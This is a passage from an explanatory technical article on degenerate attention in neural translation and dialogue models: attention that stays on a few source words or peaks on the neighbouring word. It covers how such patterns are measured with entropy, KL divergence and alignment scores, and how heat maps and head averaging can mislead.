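# Degenerate attention in sequence-to-sequence models: peaks on too few source words or on the neighbouring word

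## Attention and word alignment in a translation model

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence of symbols into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. Most of these models contain an attention mechanism, which gives every input position a weight each time the model produces an output word. The weights sum to one. When plotted, they often look like a map of which input word each output word translates, and people read the input word with the largest weight as the one being translated. Attention is degenerate when this reading is systematically wrong. In narrow word attention, the weight stays on the same one or few input words as the model produces successive output words. In adjacent-peak attention, the largest weight falls one position away from the expected word. These two names are not standard, and papers mostly use terms such as "off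 by one", "shifted", "peaky" or "attention sink".

### The encoder, the decoder and the bottleneck between them

A translation model has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source (the input sequence) and computes vectors (lists of numbers) from it. The decoder produces the target (the output sequence) one word at a time, taking the words it has already produced as input. Many systems split rare words into pieces, so a "word" here may be a fragment of one.

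Early neural translation systems passed a single fixed-length vector from encoder to decoder, however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that this vector was a bottleneck and proposed attention to relieve it. Their encoder keeps one vector per source position, and the decoder computes a new weighted sum of those vectors for every output word. On English-to-French news text, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised BLEU (a score for overlap with a human reference translation) from 17.82 to 26.75. The older design got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the new one showed no decline even at 50 words and above.

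An encoder state is the vector that the encoder keeps for one source position. Bahdanau and colleagues build it with two recurrent networks, one reading the sequence left to right and the other right to left. Each network updates a running state at every word, and the encoder state joins the two running states at that position. The state for "cat" in "the cat sleeps" therefore also contains some information about "the" and "sleeps". The paper describes each state as containing information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around its position. A weight on position two is a weight on this mixture, which is easy to forget when the position is labelled "cat".

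### One attention step

Suppose the decoder is about to produce output word number $i$. Write $h_j$ for the encoder state at source position $j$, and $s$ for the decoder state, a vector that summarises the translation so far. The computation then runs in this order:

1. **Score.** A function $a$ compares the decoder state with each encoder state and returns one number per source position: $e_{ij} = a(s, h_j)$.
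2. **Softmax.** The model exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives the attention distribution: $\alpha_{ij} = \exp(e_{ij}) / \sum_k \exp(e_{ik})$.
3. **Weighted sum.** The weights mix the encoder states into one context vector: $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$.
4. **Output word.** The decoder combines $c_i$ with its own state, computes a probability for every word in the target vocabulary, and picks one.

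In this example, a model is translating "the cat sleeps" into "le chat dort" and has produced "le" so far. The numbers are invented, and the vectors have two components, while real ones have hundreds. The decoder state is (1, 1.5). Each source word's score is the dot product of its vector and the decoder state, calculated by multiplying matching components and adding the results.

| Source word | Encoder state | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
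| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| cat | (0, 2) | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.82 |
| sleeps | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.07 |

The context vector is 0.11 × (1, 0) + 0.82 × (0, 2) + 0.07 × (−1, 1), or about (0.04, 1.71), which is close to the encoder state for "cat". In a well-trained model, the last step would give "chat" a high probability. The attention distribution peaks on "cat", as expected.

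The softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to all three scores would not change the weights. The gap of 2 between "cat" and "the" makes one weight about 7.4 times the other. The weights must sum to one at every step, even when no source word is very useful.

### Which decoder state forms the score

Bahdanau and colleagues score with the previous decoder state, $s_{i-1}$:

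$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

This is additive attention. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $v$ are trained jointly with the rest of the model. The decoder computes the attention weights before its new state $s_i$, because $s_i$ depends on the context vector $c_i$ as well as on $s_{i-1}$ and the previous output word $y_{i-1}$. Cho (2015) points out in the lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* that the state used in the score, $s_{i-1}$, therefore includes output words only up to $y_{i-2}$. Cho's scoring function adds $y_{i-1}$ as an input, unlike the 2014 formula.

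Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, compute attention scores from the current decoder state $s_i$, which already depends on $y_{i-1}$. They tried the dot product $s_i^\top h_j$, a "general" form $s_i^\top W h_j$ with a trained matrix $W$, and a form close to the additive one. They also tried a scorer that uses only the decoder state. Their model then joins the weighted sum $c_i$ to $s_i$, passes the result through one more layer and predicts the word.

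The design of Bahdanau and colleagues goes from the previous state to the weights, the context vector, the new state and then the prediction. The design of Luong and colleagues goes from the current state to the weights, the context vector and then the prediction. In both, the model fixes the weights before it chooses $y_i$, which matters for peaks next to the expected word.

### Cross-attention in a Transformer

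*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a translation model built around attention, without recurrent networks. It uses self-attention to relate positions within one sequence, and cross-attention to let the decoder attend to the encoder states, as described above.

Trained matrices turn each decoder position into a query vector and each encoder state into two vectors, a key and a value. The query and the keys determine the weights, and the weights then mix the values:

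$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. In the model of Bahdanau and colleagues, the encoder state $h_j$ serves as both key and value. When the key and value are separate vectors, a large weight can multiply a small value vector, or a small weight a large one.

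The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with $d_k = 64$ a typical score before division has a magnitude of about 8. Large scores make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one word. Multiplying the scores in the "cat" example by four would raise the weight on "cat" from 0.82 to above 0.999. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients used to adjust the parameters in training become extremely small when scores are this large.

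The Transformer also runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values. The model concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by a further matrix. The original model has 6 decoder layers with 8 cross-attention heads each, so it computes 48 cross-attention distributions over the source for every output word. As in the recurrent models, it computes all of them before choosing the word. The prediction at position $i$ depends only on outputs before $i$, because the decoder's input is offset by one position and a mask blocks later words.

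To get a single set of attention weights from such a model, an analyst therefore has to pick a layer and a rule for combining heads. In the review *Neural Machine Translation*, Stahlberg (2019) notes that these models no longer have one obvious weight matrix and tend to be harder to interpret. Averaging the heads is the simplest rule, but it can mislead. If one head gives a three-word source the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another gives (0, 0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), a two-peaked distribution that neither head produced. The average also ignores what each head's output contributes later in the model.

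How closely attention matches word alignment depends on the layer. Li (2022), in the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, reports that Garg and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer of a six-layer model and found the closest match to human-made alignments in layer five. Ferrando and Costa-jussà instead weighted the heads by an estimate of their importance. A claim that a Transformer's attention "peaks on" some word is hard to assess without knowing which layer was used and how the heads were combined.

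### Word alignment in statistical translation

Word alignment, the question of which source word an output word comes from, predates attention. It was an explicit part of the model in statistical machine translation, the dominant approach before neural models. Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define a word alignment as a set of links between positions, $A \subseteq \{(j, i)\}$, where $j$ runs over one sentence and $i$ over the other. Any set of links qualifies, so one word may link to several words or to none. They also warn that correspondence between words is subjective, and that people often find it hard to judge in idioms, in free translations, and where a function word has no counterpart.

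Collections of translated text supply sentence pairs but no links. Statistical models therefore treat the alignment $a$ as a hidden variable and sum over every value it could take:

$$\Pr(f \mid e) = \sum_a \Pr(f, a \mid e)$$

The simplest case is IBM Model 1, in which each word $f_j$ of one sentence comes from exactly one word $e_{a_j}$ of the other, or from an added "empty" word $e_0$ if it has no counterpart. All alignments are equally likely in advance. For sentences of $J$ and $I$ words,

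$$\Pr(f, a \mid e) = \frac{p(J \mid I)}{(I+1)^J} \prod_{j=1}^{J} p(f_j \mid e_{a_j})$$

Word aligners are usually trained with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with rough word-translation probabilities, uses them to calculate the probability of each link, re-estimates the translation probabilities from those links, and repeats. Across many sentence pairs, "chat" appears with "cat" more reliably than with "sleeps", so the probability of linking "chat" to "cat" rises. The aligner then outputs the most probable alignment for each pair.

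GIZA++ is the best-known tool for this. The reference page *IBM Models* traces it to GIZA, a program from a 1999 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University that Och and Ney later refined. Li explains that its default model, unlike Model 1, learns how many words a given word tends to link to (the German "übermorgen" needs four in English, "the day after tomorrow") and takes account of where the neighbouring words link. According to Li, alignments drawn from a Transformer's attention weights did not beat GIZA++ until 2020. Another common tool is fast-align, which Koehn and Knowles used in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) to link source words to the output of their translation systems. These aligners allow each word on one side only one link, so users normally run them in both directions and merge the results.

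Stahlberg points out that a phrase-based statistical system generated each target phrase from one particular source phrase, so the links between phrases showed how the system actually produced the translation.

### How to read the heat map, and why it looked like an alignment

An attention heat map is a grid with source words along one side and output words along the other. In the figures of Bahdanau and colleagues, the English source runs along the horizontal axis and each row belongs to one French output word. A cell's brightness shows the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, from black for 0 to white for 1, and the weights in each row sum to one. In Cho's matrix, each output word has a column instead, and Stahlberg's example uses dark shades for large weights. It helps to check which direction sums to one before interpreting a heat map.

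Early plots of attention weights were persuasive evidence that attention aligns words. English and French mostly share word order, and the bright cells, which mark high weights, run down the diagonal. For "European Economic Area", translated as "zone économique européenne", the word order is reversed and the bright cells run backwards through the phrase. The model learned this without being given any word alignments. Not all the plots were this clear. Li points out that in one of them the weights connecting "said" to "dit" and to a full stop are nearly equal.

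The terminology also encouraged people to read attention as alignment. Li counts over 20 uses of "alignment" in the 2014 paper and three of "attention", and the paper describes $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $i$ is aligned to, or translated from, source word $j$. Luong and colleagues called word alignments a "by-product" of attention and extracted them by taking the source word with the highest weight. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) lists four papers from 2016 alone that treated attention as similar to traditional alignment. It found that the two agreed closely for nouns, but that attention sometimes captured information beyond alignment.

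There is a formal resemblance too. Under Model 1, the probability that $f_j$ links to $e_i$, given both sentences, works out as

$$\Pr(a_j = i \mid f, e) = \frac{p(f_j \mid e_i)}{\sum_{i'} p(f_j \mid e_{i'})}$$

The formula gives non-negative weights over positions that sum to one, like an attention distribution. But it uses $f_j$, which is available because an aligner works on two complete sentences. Attention has to produce its weights without $f_j$.

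Attention also differs from a statistical alignment in what its weights multiply. Attention averages the encoder states and makes one prediction from the mixture, $p(y_i \mid \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j)$. If it were a hidden alignment in the statistical sense, the model would make a separate prediction from each source position and average the predictions, roughly $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, p(y_i \mid h_j)$. Each position would then contribute a definite share of the output word's probability, which it does not do under attention. Bahdanau and colleagues state that they do not treat the alignment as a latent variable. Koehn and Knowles argue that attention has a broader role than alignment, since translating a verb may also call for weight on its subject, and Stahlberg considers it wrong to think of the attention matrix as a soft version of a statistical word alignment.

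Cho, a co-author of the 2014 paper, wrote in notes a year later that the goal had been to predict the correct output, not "to get these pretty figures" or to build an interpretable model. In the same notes, Cho described cases in which the attention mechanism goes unused, and called them degenerate. If the scoring function returns the same number for every position, each output word receives the plain average of the encoder states, so the model again relies on a single fixed vector. Much the same happens if the encoder marks its final states in some recognisable way and the scoring function favours them at every step. Cho argued that designers should not explicitly make such cases unlikely, because a model must be able to ignore the mechanism when the data lack the structure it was built for.

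## Two ways an attention distribution can go wrong, and how to measure them

In Cho's degenerate cases, attention gives the model no more than a single fixed vector would. Narrow word attention and adjacent-peak attention are harder to notice because each attention distribution, viewed alone, can look like a good one, with a single high peak and little weight elsewhere. An analyst can detect the fault only by comparing the distributions for successive output words with one another or with a word alignment.

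### Definitions

At output step $i$, let $p_i$ be the source position with the largest attention weight. Let $a_i$ be the position of the source word that output word $i$ translates, according to a reference alignment from human annotators or an aligner such as fast-align.

- Narrow word attention: over a run of output steps with different $a_i$, the peaks $p_i$ stay on the same one or few source positions, and those positions hold most of the weight.
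- Adjacent-peak attention: for most output words, the peak is one position away from the aligned word, so $|p_i - a_i| = 1$.

Neither pattern has an agreed threshold, so an analyst has to decide how many steps make a run and what share of words counts as "most", and should report both choices.

Successive attention peaks on the same source word are an error only when the output words need different source words. In Li's example, the two English words "diplomatic relations" align to one Chinese word, so two successive peaks on that word are correct when a model translates it into English.

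Adjacent-peak attention covers two kinds of displacement. In a source shift, the peak moves along the source sentence, so that $p_i = a_i + 1$ or $a_i - 1$. In a step shift, the peak is right for the next or previous output word, so that $p_i = a_{i+1}$ or $a_{i-1}$. The two look identical if both languages use the same word order, so an analyst can tell which shift a model has only from sentences with some reordering. For example, when "the black cat sleeps" is translated as "le chat noir dort", the aligned positions are 1, 3, 2, 4. A source shift to the right puts the peaks on 2, 4, 3, 5, where position 5 is the token marking the end of the source sequence. Attention that runs one step early puts the first three peaks on 3, 2, 4.

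### Three matrices with equally sharp rows

Suppose three models translate "the cat sleeps well" as "le chat dort bien". The source has five positions, counting the end token. In this invented example, each model gives 0.80 of its attention weight to one position and 0.05 to each of the others. The models differ only in which position gets the 0.80.

| Output word | Expected source word | Peak in matrix A (correct) | Peak in matrix B (narrow) | Peak in matrix C (shifted) |
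| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| le | the | the | sleeps | cat |
| chat | cat | cat | sleeps | sleeps |
| dort | sleeps | sleeps | sleeps | well |
| bien | well | well | sleeps | end token |

Matrices B and C have the same row for "chat", so that row alone isn't enough to tell which pattern the model has. Matrix B even has two peaks next to the expected word, at "chat" and "bien". Identifying narrow word attention or adjacent-peak attention therefore requires a whole matrix, and preferably many.

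The next table applies the usual measures. Its last column is Cho's constant scoring function, which gives every position a weight of 0.20.

| Measure | A (correct) | B (narrow) | C (shifted) | Constant scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row entropy, in nats | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.61 |
| Effective number of words | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Mean KL divergence from the average row | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
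| Match score | 4/4 | 1/4 | 0/4 | no peak |
| Mass on the aligned word | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Alignment error rate | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | no links |
| Peak offsets | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +2, +1, 0, −1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | none |
| Match score after moving each peak one position left | 0/4 | 1/4 | 4/4 | no peak |

No single measure detects both patterns and tells them apart. Entropy is the same for all three sharp matrices. The KL divergence separates the narrow matrix from the correct one but is the same for the shifted matrix and the correct one. The match score and the mass fall for both faults, but they also fall when attention is diffuse or the reference alignment is wrong, so a low value is mostly a reason to look further. A reasonable minimum is to use row entropy, the KL divergence and the offsets together.

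### Measures that need only the weights

Row entropy measures how widely one attention distribution spreads its weight. Mishra (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, uses the standard formula and averages it over the output words:

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight, and $\ln n$ when $n$ positions share it equally. In the example, the peak contributes 0.18 and the four small weights together contribute 0.60, for a total of 0.78 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The exponential of the entropy, here about 2.2, is the number of equally weighted words that would have the same entropy.

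That figure is easy to misread, since no row in the example favours two words. A row that splits its weight 0.60 to 0.40 between two words has an entropy of only 0.67, lower than that of the rows with one clear peak. To compare sentences of different lengths, analysts often divide the entropy by $\ln n$, which gives 0.48 here. With 20 source positions, a peak of 0.80 and the rest spread evenly, the normalised entropy would be 0.36, so the same peak looks sharper in a longer sentence.

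The second measure compares each row with the average row, $\bar\alpha_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \alpha_{ij}$, where $m$ is the number of output words:

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\bar\alpha_j}$$

The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *Translation vs. Dialogue* (Hu, Le and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare attention in the two tasks. In the narrow matrix every row equals the average, so $D$ is 0. In the correct matrix the average row gives 0.2375 to each of the four words and 0.05 to the end token. Each row then contributes $0.80 \ln(0.80/0.2375) + 3 \times 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.2375)$, or 0.97 − 0.23 = 0.74. KL divergence is not symmetric, and measuring the average row against each row gives 0.82, so papers need to state the direction.

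$D$ equals the entropy of the average row minus the mean entropy of the rows, here 1.52 − 0.78. It can therefore be low either because the rows are sharp and all alike, as in the narrow matrix, or because they are all flat, as with the constant scorer. Row entropy is low in the first case and high in the second.

Neither measure can detect a shift of attention to a neighbouring word. Shuffling the source positions in the same way in every row would leave both values unchanged, because neither formula uses the order of the positions or the identity of the words. Finding adjacent-peak attention requires a reference alignment.

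### Measures that need a reference alignment

Koehn and Knowles define two such measures. The match score is the share of output words whose most heavily weighted source word is the one that fast-align links to them. The probability mass score is the attention weight on the linked word, averaged over output words. In the narrow matrix, it is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.05)/4, or about 0.24. Narrow attention usually gains some mass this way, because the source word it peaks on is the correct one for some output word. On real systems, Koehn and Knowles measured a match score of 14.9% for German to English and scores between 72.5% and 78.0% for five other translation directions.

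Koehn and Knowles leave out output words that have no links. They count an output word with $n$ links as a match when its $n$ linked source words are the $n$ with the most weight. For the mass score, they add up the weights of all the linked words. Mishra instead averages over links and calls the result "alignment agreement". For an output word with two linked source words, each with a weight of 0.45, Koehn and Knowles would record 0.90 and Mishra 0.45, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

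Research on word alignment mostly uses the alignment error rate (AER). Human annotators mark clear links as sure and debatable ones as possible. Sure links also count as possible. If $S$ and $P$ are the sets of sure and possible links and $L$ is the set of predicted links, then

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|L \cap S| + |L \cap P|}{|L| + |S|}$$

To score attention this way, an analyst first has to turn it into links, most simply by linking each output word to the source word it attends to most. If all four expected links in the example are sure, the narrow matrix has one correct link and an AER of 1 − (1 + 1)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. When every reference link is sure and each output word has exactly one link, AER equals one minus the match score.

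AER does not penalise an aligner for leaving out links marked as only possible. If two of four expected links are sure and the other two only possible, an aligner that outputs all four has an AER of 0, and so does one that outputs only the two sure links. Fraser, a word alignment researcher, observed that systems tuned to minimise AER tend to predict very few links and get unreasonably good scores, such as 5% on one French–English test set. A low AER is also weak evidence of good translation. In *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, Fraser and Marcu (2007) pointed out that none of the many papers from the previous five years had shown that a significant drop in AER led to significantly better translations. They were writing about statistical systems, and there is less reason to expect a connection in neural models, which do not need explicit alignments.

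The most direct test for adjacent-peak attention is a histogram of the peak offsets $d_i = p_i - a_i$ for every output word in a test set. Correct attention produces a spike at 0, and a source shift produces a spike at +1 or −1. Narrow attention produces a wide spread, because the peak stays still while the aligned position moves. The histogram should keep the sign of each offset, because without it the narrow matrix's offsets become 2, 1, 0, 1, and half the words seem to have adjacent peaks.

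To check a suspected offset, the analyst moves every peak by that offset and recalculates the match score. In the shifted matrix, moving the peaks one position to the left raises the score from 0/4 to 4/4. In the narrow matrix, no move raises it above 1/4. To test for a step shift, the analyst instead compares each peak with the aligned position of the next or previous output word.

### Cases that look similar

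"Narrow" here means that attention does not move across output steps. Sharp rows are not a fault in themselves, because the correct matrix has rows just as sharp as those of the narrow one, and a perfect one-to-one alignment would have rows with an entropy of 0.

Some designs concentrate attention deliberately. In hard attention, the model selects a single source position at each step. In local attention, it gives weight only to positions within a fixed distance $D$ of a chosen centre (*Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems*, 2020). In an English-to-German test, local attention with a predicted centre did better than the other single models. Both designs limit how much of the source the model can use at one step, but the selected position or window can move at the next, so they are cases of narrow word attention only if the position or window fails to move. Both still allow a shift,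 since the model can select the neighbouring word instead of the correct one.

Diffuse attention is a problem for any measure based on peaks. A row such as (0.24, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19) has a maximum, but a small change in the scores could move it to another source word, so the offset of that maximum means little. Match scores and offset histograms are easier to trust when the analyst also reports row entropy or leaves out rows with no clear peak.

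Cho's constant scorer is the extreme case of diffuse attention. It has the highest possible entropy, while narrow attention can have very low entropy. Both have a KL divergence near 0, so the decoder receives nearly the same context vector at every step. In the narrow matrix, that vector is always $0.80\,h_3$ plus 0.05 of each other encoder state. Cho's other case, with constant high weight on the encoder's two end states, fits the definition of narrow word attention.

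### Does low entropy predict good alignments?

The best direct evidence comes from work on languages with few written records. Boito, Villavicencio and Besacier (2019), in *Empirical Evaluation of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Word Discovery in Low-resource Settings*, trained models to translate French words into unsegmented sequences of phonemes (units of sound) in English or in Mboshi, a Bantu language of Congo-Brazzaville. They then grouped neighbouring phonemes whose attention distributions peaked on the same French word. If the attention was good, the groups should be real words. The method therefore requires repeated peaks on one French word, but the peak must move to another at the end of each English or Mboshi word.

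The researchers introduced average normalised entropy (ANE) to judge the attention matrices without a reference alignment. ANE is the entropy of each phoneme's attention distribution divided by the logarithm of the source length, averaged over the phonemes. They compared it with the F-score for word boundaries, which combines the share of proposed boundaries that were correct with the share of true boundaries found. Lower entropy went with better boundaries, and the correlation between ANE and F-score was −0.98 for recurrent networks, −0.97 for convolutional networks and −0.66 for Transformers.

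These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because differences between tasks could account for much of them. Each correlation covers 30 runs, which mix translation with an easier task, aligning phonemes to words of the same language. The easier task produced both lower entropy and better boundaries. For recurrent networks on Mboshi, *Investigating Alignment Interpretability for Low-resource NMT* (Boito, Villavicencio and Besacier, 2021) reports an entropy of 0.15 and an F-score of 92.5 on the same-language task, against 0.49 and 74.0 on translation. Within the translation task alone, however, lower entropy still went with a higher F-score across the three architectures. The convolutional network had an entropy of 0.64 and an F-score of 68.2, and the Transformer 0.74 and 66.4.

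Entropy also helped identify individual words. On the small English set of about 5,000 sentences, 71% of the word types with an entropy of at most 0.1 were real words, but these covered only 0.5% of the vocabulary. Without a threshold, precision was 15% and coverage 35%. On Mboshi, the same threshold raised precision from 22% to 72%. The 2021 study then split the Mboshi sentences into four groups by how hard they were to align with fast-align. Among word types with an entropy below 0.2, precision was 68.8% in the easiest group and 47.8% in the hardest. Analysts would most want a signal in the hard sentences, but a sharp peak was less reliable there.

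Attention can have low entropy and still peak on the wrong word. In the English result with the lowest entropy, the model correctly found the word "sir", but its attention linked it to the end token. "Sir" often comes last in a sentence, so the peak may have been one position too far to the right, or the end token may have collected weight. The boundary score would not count either as a mistake. If every peak moved one word to the right, the peaks would still change at the same phonemes, so the proposed boundaries would be the same. The study therefore supports entropy as a rough guide to usable segmentation, but provides little evidence about adjacent-peak attention.

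Boito and colleagues also used low entropy to choose which Transformer head to analyse. That rule cannot be used to choose between the correct, narrow and shifted matrices in the worked example. Boito and colleagues report no significant difference between using this rule and averaging the last layer's heads, but they also report that averaged heads performed significantly worse, so it is unclear how much the choice mattered.

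### Drawing attention

A heat map shows both patterns clearly if the reader interprets its rows and colours correctly. The narrow matrix appears as a vertical stripe and the shifted one as a diagonal displaced by one column. Mishra plots the same attention matrix in four versions: raw, normalised by row, normalised by column, and passed through a softmax. These versions are not interchangeable. Column normalisation divides each weight by the total for its source position. In the narrow matrix, all four weights in the "sleeps" column are 0.80 and all the others are 0.05, so every cell becomes 0.25 and the stripe disappears into a uniform grey. A second softmax turns weights of 0.80 and 0.05 into 0.35 and 0.16, which makes sharp attention look diffuse.

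Row labels can also create the appearance of a step shift. Each decoder step has an input word and an output word, and a programmer can label the row with either. Suppose someone labels the rows of the correct matrix with the decoder's input. The row for "le" then holds the weights the model used to predict "chat", and it peaks on "cat". The row for "chat" peaks on "sleeps" and the row for "dort" on "well", exactly as in the shifted matrix. It is worth checking the plotting code before looking for a cause in the model.

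This distinction comes up in *SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), which presents an interactive tool for translation models and similar systems. The tool shows the source and output words in two rows, connected by lines whose width shows the attention weight. In one debugging session, the researchers examine why a model failed to translate the German "dunkel" (dark). A thick line connects the output word "gets" to "dunkel", and they read it as correct attention for predicting the next word. The tool also lists training sentences that produced similar internal states, and users can move the highlighted word in those sentences one place left or right.

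Seq2Seq-Vis leaves out the lowest quarter of the attention weights at each output step, which makes the main connections easier to see but understates how diffuse the attention is. The remaining lines can still link an output word to more than one source word. In a German-to-English example, the output word "he" is linked to its counterpart "er" and to later words, including the distant verb "gesprochen" (spoken). Users can also overwrite the attention weights for an output word and see how the output changes, which gives some evidence beyond the picture itself about what the model uses.

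An attention head may behave differently on other text. HeadVis (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool from the AI company Anthropic, addresses this problem by showing a chosen head's attention on many examples from a broad dataset. It also plots all of a model's heads by measures such as layer or a score for a known behaviour. The paper applies the tool to decoder-only language models, which have no separate encoder and therefore only self-attention. HeadVis can also break down an attention score by the features that contributed to it, which are recognisable pieces of content in the model's internal vectors.

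Two of its examples concern peaks in unexpected places. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends between the pieces of a split word, such as from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". It does the same for years, which the model receives in two pieces (1776 becomes "1" and "776"). On a map of pieces this looks like attention to a neighbour, but on a map of whole words it would be attention within one word. The head also connects line breaks to earlier line breaks, which is unrelated to the other two behaviours.

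In another head, the token "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave a weight of 0.87 to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head was responding to information in the vector that the word "a" does not express. The word labels on a cross-attention map may likewise not show what information the vectors at those positions contain.

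### Choices that create or hide a pattern

Reference alignments usually link whole words, while attention weights often belong to pieces of words. Koehn and Knowles therefore add up the weights over the pieces of a source word and average the distributions over the pieces of an output word. Both steps are sensible, but they can move a peak. If a short word has a weight of 0.40 and each of the four pieces of a rare word has 0.15, the peak is on the short word before merging and on the rare word, with 0.60, afterwards. Merging also completely hides a shift of the peak from the first piece of a word to the second. If the pieces are left unmerged and counted as words, correct attention can look narrow, because an output word in four pieces can produce four peaks in a row on one source word.

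Averaging heads can hide a shift too. Suppose the middle of three neighbouring source words is the correct one, and two heads give the three words weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The first head peaks too far left and the second too far right, but their average, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), peaks on the correct word.

Averaging heads can also create narrow attention. Suppose one head has the correct matrix and two others always put 0.80 on the end token. The average gives 0.55 to the end token and 0.30 to the aligned word at every step, so the match score is 0/4 despite the correct head. This is a realistic concern because Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found that the end token took 78–87% of the cross-attention weight in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, summed over all layers, heads and steps for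 four African target languages.

Mutisya and Mugane delete the weights on the end token, language tags and punctuation, then rescale the rest to sum to one. This raised their measure of how evenly attention spreads over the source (its cosine similarity to a uniform distribution) from 36.7% to 70.7%. In the three-head example, removing the end token restores the match score to 4/4. The size of the peak depends on the order of the steps. The aligned word gets 0.67 if the analyst averages the heads before filtering, and 0.45 if the analyst filters each head first, as Mutisya and Mugane do. Filtering can also erase a real pattern. In the shifted matrix, the peak for "bien" is on the end token, and deleting that token's weight leaves four equal weights of 0.25.

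The easiest way to misjudge a model's attention is probably to plot an unrepresentative sentence. If the attention peak were wrong for a quarter of output words, independently of one another, about 32% of four-word translations would have every peak in the right place, and 0.4% would have every peak in the wrong place. In a test set of 3,000 such sentences, that is roughly 950 heat maps with no wrong peaks and a dozen with only wrong ones. Real errors are likely to cluster, which would make both extremes more common. Koehn and Knowles's plot of a German sentence with every peak off by one would have been weak evidence without the match score over many sentences that they published with it.

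## Attention that stays on the same few source words

Word attention may be more likely to stay on a few source words in models that reply to a message than in models that translate it, because a reply may need only the general topic, while a translation has to account for most of the source words in turn.

### The same model trained on translation and on dialogue

For both translation and dialogue, Hu and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM (a common kind of recurrent network) with attention, using the same layer sizes, vocabulary limit and learning rate. The translation data were 2.08 million sentence pairs, with Chinese-to-English test sets. The dialogue data were English exchanges from Twitter and 1.61 million Chinese question-and-answer pairs about films.

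They then measured how much the attention rows within a sentence differ from their average, using the mean KL divergence $D$ from the previous section. It was 1.202 for translation and 0.036 for dialogue. A value of 0.036 means the rows are nearly identical. If attention alternated between weights of (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63) on two source words, $D$ would already be about 0.034 nats. Shorter outputs can't explain the gap, because although $D$ can't exceed the logarithm of the number of output words, that limit is 1.10 even for a three-word reply.

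Hu and colleagues conclude that all the words of a reply focus on roughly the same few words of the message. Their measurement supports the claim that the focus stays roughly the same, but not that it falls on only a few words, because $D$ is also near 0 when every row is flat. Their example heat map seems to show a shared subset of words, although they describe the links as much weaker than in translation. They later call dialogue attention "more smeared" than translation attention, which would suggest flat rows. It is therefore unclear whether their dialogue model attends to a few words or has diffuse attention that barely changes. The mean row entropy for each task would help to settle this.

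Their explanation is that a message only loosely determines the reply. To measure this, they asked four PhD students to reply to 300 messages and scored each reply against the others. The average BLEU score was 8.59 for replies, compared with 42.63 for human translations of the same sentence. If many different replies can follow "Did you like the film?", training does little to link particular words of the reply to particular words of the question. From such data, the model may learn to use little more than a fixed summary of the message.

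The decoder states fit this explanation. In dialogue, their average similarity was 0.730 and their average variance per dimension was 5.73, compared with 0.496 and 9.13 in translation. But the model computes its attention scores from the decoder state, so similar states tend to produce similar attention rows whatever made the states similar, and this is therefore not independent evidence. The comparison also covers only decoder states, so it is weak evidence about how much of the message the encoder retained.

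A dialogue model with a nearly constant attention distribution can still use the message, because a context vector that hardly changes within a reply can influence what the reply is about. Hu and colleagues estimated how strongly small changes to the context vector and to the decoder state affect the output probabilities. When they used derivatives, the context vector had the larger effect, especially in dialogue. When they used small random disturbances, the decoder state had a larger share in dialogue than it had with derivatives, so the exact balance depends on the method.

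Concentrated attention was also correlated with accuracy in only one of the tasks, translation, where sentences with lower row entropy had fewer prediction errors. In dialogue, the correlation was below 0.03. Low entropy is therefore not a general sign of a healthy model, and in one kind of translation it can mean the opposite.

### Attention in hallucinated translations

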